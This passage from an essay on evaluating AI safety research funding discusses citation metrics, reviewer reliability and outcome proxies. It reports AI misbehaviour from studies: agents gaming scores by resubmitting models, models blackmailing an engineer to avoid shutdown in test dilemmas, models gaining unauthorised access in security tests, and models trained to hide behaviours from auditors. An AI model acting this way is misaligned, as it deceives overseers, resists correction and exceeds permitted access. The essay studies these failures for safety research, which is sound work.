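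For comparison, 28 safety researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the checks for damage and scored above zero.

This doesn't show that the agents had better ideas, because they tried about 150 methods for each problem, while the researchers contributed about four and could not revise them after seeing the results. If every idea had the same chance of being the best, the agents would win on all seven problems about 80% of the time. Chen and colleagues don't regard the test as a direct comparison. They conclude that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

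In a fairer test of the researchers' ideas, the agents started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well. Choosing the right proposal at the start seems to matter less when agents can drop a bad idea within hours than when a funder has to wait two years for results.

Novelty seems to have appealed to the researchers in *TASTE*, but it was an unreliable guide to results. Chen and colleagues made some agents use only methods that a language model rated as sufficiently novel. In automated audits, where another model tries to provoke bad behaviour, the resulting method did much better than the usual one on power-seeking and worse on sycophancy. This is only suggestive because there was one method for each problem, but expert opinion alone could not have revealed the difference.

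Measured results also have weaknesses. A monitoring system detected cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those cases the agent had resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score. To check that the improvements were real, Chen and colleagues used a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The agents' top method outperformed the original model on this benchmark for all ten problems. The improvements also carried over to larger models.

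The biggest limitation is that somebody must already know about a failure and have a test for it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Those failures could become dangerous in more capable systems. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training. So even a reliable score for reducing deception in a small model wouldn't show how much the method reduces the risk from a much more capable one.

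### Citations as a measure of research taste

Citations can be counted without convening a panel or running an experiment. *TastyBench* (Mahajan, Yilin and yix, 2025) used them to test whether models can recognise promising AI research in general. It ranked papers by citation velocity, the rate at which a paper collects citations, measured as the slope of a straight line fitted to the paper's running citation total at fixed intervals. A paper with totals of 10, 20 and 30 citations after one, two and three quarters has a velocity of 10 per quarter.

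Mahajan and colleagues consider this a decent measure of how much a paper accelerated its field, because it favours practical improvements that other researchers can reuse. Accelerating the field is a questionable goal for safety research. A paper on a technique that makes all AI training cheaper could be cited quickly and also hasten the arrival of dangerous systems. A paper that persuades one company to abandon an unsafe design might prevent more harm with far fewer citations.

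Citation velocity also doesn't show whether experts would value the safety papers that are cited quickly. Researchers could test this by having experts score a sample of older safety papers without seeing the authors or citation counts, then comparing the scores with the citations.

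## Which lessons carry over to AI safety research?

In the national exercises, citations matched the physics panels' judgments fairly well when each department submitted many papers, the field had settled citation habits, and some years had passed since publication. AI safety research meets few of these conditions.

### What the findings depended on

Averaging cancels the errors in single papers only when there are many papers. The average physics department submitted 157 outputs to REF 2014. The Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI counted 57 papers on frontier AI safety from all of China in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). A large company's safety team may publish enough for averaging to work, but a group with five papers does not. In the earlier example, a correlation of 0.30 for single papers rose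 only to 0.50 for averages of five. So the finding that citations work about as well as a second panel for judging physics departments does not extend to small safety groups.

Most safety funders also choose individual projects, which makes a group's average less useful to them. For example, Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on models that anyone can download. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* collects projects from four training programmes for safety researchers and compares them to bets. Traag and Waltman defend citations on the grounds that errors about single papers cancel out, but this argument fails when the money goes to one project. It holds if a funder is deciding whether to support a whole research centre for five years, provided the centre's past work is a good guide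 to its future work.

Field-normalised citations need a stable group of similar papers. Databases probably classify much safety research as computer science, where citations agreed poorly with the REF panel even for whole departments. A separate category for safety would be growing fast. Concordia's monthly count rose by nearly 60% in the ten months after June 2025, from about 36, though two months are weak evidence of a trend. Growth of 60% a year would by itself give last year's papers about 60% more citations. A funder therefore can't use citation scores to decide whether to move money into safety research, or from an old safety topic to a new one.

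Citations also take years to build up, as HEFCE's low correlations for recent papers showed. Safety funders usually have to decide before a project has produced any papers, and a method for supervising this year's AI systems may be obsolete by the time its citations are informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Citations could still help someone looking back at the safety papers of 2020.

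Finally, the calculations about panels assume that reviewers' mistakes are independent. That may not hold in safety research, a small field where many people know each other. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, is too close to Anthropic to be a check on it. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), does ask that evaluators be independent, including by holding no equity in the company.

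That rule deals with conflicts of interest, but reviewers with no money at stake can still make the same mistakes as each other. People who work and talk together may come to find the same projects exciting, and adding more such reviewers would improve the average less than the Spearman-Brown formula predicts.

The evidence that reviewers are inconsistent probably does carry over, because it doesn't depend on any of these conditions. The safety researchers in *TASTE* were no more consistent than reviewers in other fields.

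### When a few projects hold most of the value

How much a poor score costs depends on how unequal the projects are. After REF 2014, a 4\* output earned a university only a few times as much as a 3\* output. Safety projects could differ far more, because a project's value is roughly a product of several factors:

- the chance that the problem it addresses will arise
- the share of the problem that its method would solve
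- the chance that developers will adopt the method
- the chance that nobody else would have done the same work soon

A project three times as good as another on all four is 81 times as valuable.

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of several unrelated terms tends to follow a bell curve. If the natural logarithm of each of the four factors has a standard deviation of 1, the logarithm of a project's value has a standard deviation of √4 = 2, and the average project is worth about seven times the median one. These numbers are illustrative because they follow from an assumed spread, not from data on safety projects.

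Now suppose that all projects cost the same and a funder picks the top tenth by a score that has a correlation r with the logarithm of value. The share of all value that the funder captures is

share = Φ(2r − 1.28)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The number 1.28 is the cut-off for the top tenth, in standard deviations, and 2 is the spread of log value. The formula comes from counting each project in proportion to its value. This moves the curve of log value up by two standard deviations, which moves the curve of scores up by 2r, and the funder captures whatever part of the moved curve lies above the cut-off.

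| Correlation of score with log value | Share captured, standard deviation 1 | Share captured, standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 16% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 19% | 32% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 47% |
| 1 | 39% | 76% |

With the wider spread, raising the correlation between scores and log value from 0.3 to 0.4 gets the funder about 27% more value from the same budget. The funder could gain that much by using more reviewers. If one reviewer's score has a correlation of 0.3 with log value and a reliability of 0.34, the average score of four independent reviewers has a correlation of 0.42 and captures 33%.

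Suppose a funder knows exactly which institutions have the best projects on average but can't tell projects at the same institution apart. If institutions account for a tenth of the variation in log value, an institution's average log value has a correlation of √0.1 = 0.32 with the log value of a single project. Funding everything at the top tenth of institutions would capture 26% of the value, hardly more than choosing single projects by a score with a correlation of 0.3. So even a citation indicator that ranked safety groups perfectly would miss most of the value.

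The model leaves out projects that do harm, for example by making dangerous systems cheaper to build, because a negative value has no logarithm. It also assumes the score works as well among the best projects as among the rest. If safety reviewers are as inconsistent about the best work as the NeurIPS committees were, the true shares are lower than those in the table.

### Outcomes that stand in for safety

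A funder needs a later outcome to check how good a score is. Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend, and Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls the success of this research "enormously challenging" to measure. Common failures are easier to count, so the obvious substitute is a drop in the failure rate on a standard test.

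*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a test can mislead. Its test put models in fictional dilemmas where they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on thousands of similar dilemmas with carefully written responses cut this to about 3%, and a larger set cut it to about 1%. But this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits.

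The team then trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. This produced the same improvement on the test with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on an audit. An assessor who saw only the test results would have rated the two methods as equally good. Kutasov and colleagues think training close to the test is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

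A funder who scores safety projects by benchmark results should therefore use a test that the researchers did not know about and that differs a lot from their training data. Once researchers begin choosing methods by their results on that test, it is no longer independent of their work. Results on one model may also not hold for another. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on earlier.

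Low risk is an even weaker sign that safety research worked. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because safeguards or alignment training had worked. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's report, but Anthropic's argument also starts from capabilities. The first claim in that section of its *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also included limited capabilities among its reasons.

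If a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, there will be no catastrophe whether or not the safety research was any good. The absence of harm becomes more informative as models get stronger, but waiting to see whether harm occurs also becomes very dangerous.

Smaller incidents do happen, and a funder could count those, but the count depends on how thoroughly someone searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The first search, of about 141,000 session records, found three. The fourth was in a set of records that this search had missed and that staff came across while collecting material for METR. A wider search of about 481 million records found the same four and no others as severe.

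The second search found all four cases, which is fairly reassuring. A search that could detect only half of such cases would find all four 6% of the time. But this calculation is too favourable, because the searchers already knew about the four cases when they designed the search. A company that had stopped after the first search would have reported fewer incidents and looked safer.

### Flaws that researchers plant on purpose

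Researchers who plant a flaw in a model know the right answer, as did those who planted errors in medical manuscripts. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and trained the models not to admit the behaviour. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

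The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58%. That tool used a second model to write many different text openings, had the target model continue them, and passed the results to the agent. Tools that examined or altered the target's internal workings generally helped less. One meant to make the target more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

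Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence when tested on their own but didn't help the agent find the flaw. The agent sometimes hardly used the tool and sometimes couldn't separate the useful output from the noise. A reviewer who read only a paper about such a tool might reasonably call it a success, so a funder learns more from a test in which somebody uses the tool for its intended purpose.

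The results depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues planted the flaw. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in about 85% of runs on models that learned the flaw from documents describing it. The overall figure of 58% implies a success rate of only about 31% on models that learned it from example conversations. A flaw that arises by accident might resemble neither kind, so these percentages aren't reliable estimates of the chance of catching one. The scoring also ignores false alarms, so the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Tests with planted flaws are still the best available evidence for comparing auditing methods, but they can't be used to judge AI policy research or theoretical work.

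### An assessment that funders could run

No single outcome is good enough to judge the whole field, but funders could learn much more about how well they choose proposals. A feasible study would use about 100 proposals, including some that funders had rejected or ranked in the middle, because a sample of only the top-scoring ones would understate how well scores predict outcomes. If nobody would otherwise carry out the lower-scoring projects, a funder could fund a few of them at random.

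1. **Double scoring.** Two pairs of reviewers score every proposal, and later the finished work. Everyone records a score before any discussion, and the organisers keep these first scores so that they can measure reliability.
2. **Hidden authors and venues.** Reviewers don't see names, institutions, journals or citation counts. This will often fail in such a small field, since a paper that trains an unreleased Claude model obviously comes from Anthropic. Reviewers should therefore write down who they think the authors are. For a random part of the sample, the organisers could reveal the names to one pair and measure the effect.
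3. **Separate scores for rigour and importance.** The importance score could have a part for each of the four factors of value. If one reviewer thinks a problem has a 40% chance of arising and another thinks 2%, a single overall score would hide the reason for their disagreement.
4. **Recorded forecasts.** Reviewers give probabilities for events that somebody can check within two years. Will another team reproduce the main result? Will the method halve the failure rate on a test that its authors have never seen? Has a major developer reported using it?
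5. **Rescoring.** After three years, and perhaps again after six, new reviewers who don't know the original scores judge the same projects with the benefit of hindsight.

A standard way to grade the forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. If 30% of the events happen, someone who always forecasts that base rate will average 0.21, so a reviewer has to average less than that to show any skill at telling projects apart.

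The organisers should publish the anonymised scores and the reasons for them. ANVUR's critics in Italy had to wait years for such data. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, similarly argues that outside investigators of AI companies should share as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control. Sharing the evidence would let outsiders judge the evaluators as well as the companies.

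### Objections

The design takes a lot of time from busy reviewers, most of whom would otherwise be doing safety research. With four reviewers per project and three hours per review, one round of 100 projects takes 1,200 hours. Three rounds, covering the proposals, the finished work and the same projects three years later, take 3,600 hours, or about two years of full-time work. At $150 an hour, that costs $540,000, as much as eleven of the largest Thinking Machines grants.

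Whether the assessment is worth its cost depends on the size of the budget it helps allocate. In the illustrative model, if the results helped a group of funders raise the correlation between their scores and log value from 0.3 to 0.4, the gain on $10 million of grants would be about $2.7 million. A funder with $1 million a year would not recover the cost of the assessment in the first two years.

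The sample is also small. With 100 projects, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.1, so the assessment could probably distinguish a good score from a nearly useless one, but not a score that correlates at 0.4 with later outcomes from one that correlates at 0.3. Noise in those outcomes would make every difference harder to detect. Using 400 projects would halve the error but quadruple the cost, so it would make more sense for several funders to share one assessment than for each to run its own.

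A harder problem is that the experts may share one outlook, and the rescoring would then repeat the original mistakes. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that the AI safety community largely saw the year's incidents as a crisis for alignment, and they look for a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity experts. Reviewers from the two groups might score a project on containing AI agents very differently. The assessment's funders may also share an outlook. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) mentions the OpenAI Foundation and employees of AI companies as sources of safety funding, and suspects that other large donors also have much of their wealth tied to AI.

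Mixing reviewers from different communities would help. Suppose a reviewer's score is the sum of a project's log value (variance 1), the outlook of the reviewer's community (variance 1) and a personal error (variance 2), all unrelated:

| Reviewers | Correlation of average score with log value |
|---|---|
| One | 0.50 |
| Four from one community | 0.63 |
| Unlimited number from one community | 0.71 |
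| Two from each of two communities | 0.71 |

A panel of four reviewers from two communities does as well as a panel of any size from one. But the mixed panel would look worse if panels were judged by how much their members agree, because two reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.50 within a community and only 0.25 between communities. The calculation assumes that outsiders' personal errors are no larger than insiders'. That may be optimistic, since outside experts disagreed more than panel members did in the Norwegian data.

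Much of the relevant work is also secret. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Even people who could see that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. An assessment based on published work would miss companies' unpublished safety research and might favour academic projects simply because reviewers can read all of them.

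Finally, the assessment could change what it measures. If funders used the forecasts to allocate money, researchers would prefer projects with quick, checkable results at the expense of theoretical work. A high score could also bring a project more funding and attention, which would make it more likely to succeed and make the reviewers seem better at forecasting than they were. To limit both effects, the organisers could keep the scores secret until the rescoring and use them only to compare ways of choosing projects. The funders would have to wait at least three years for that comparison, and by then they might be choosing projects about very different AI systems.
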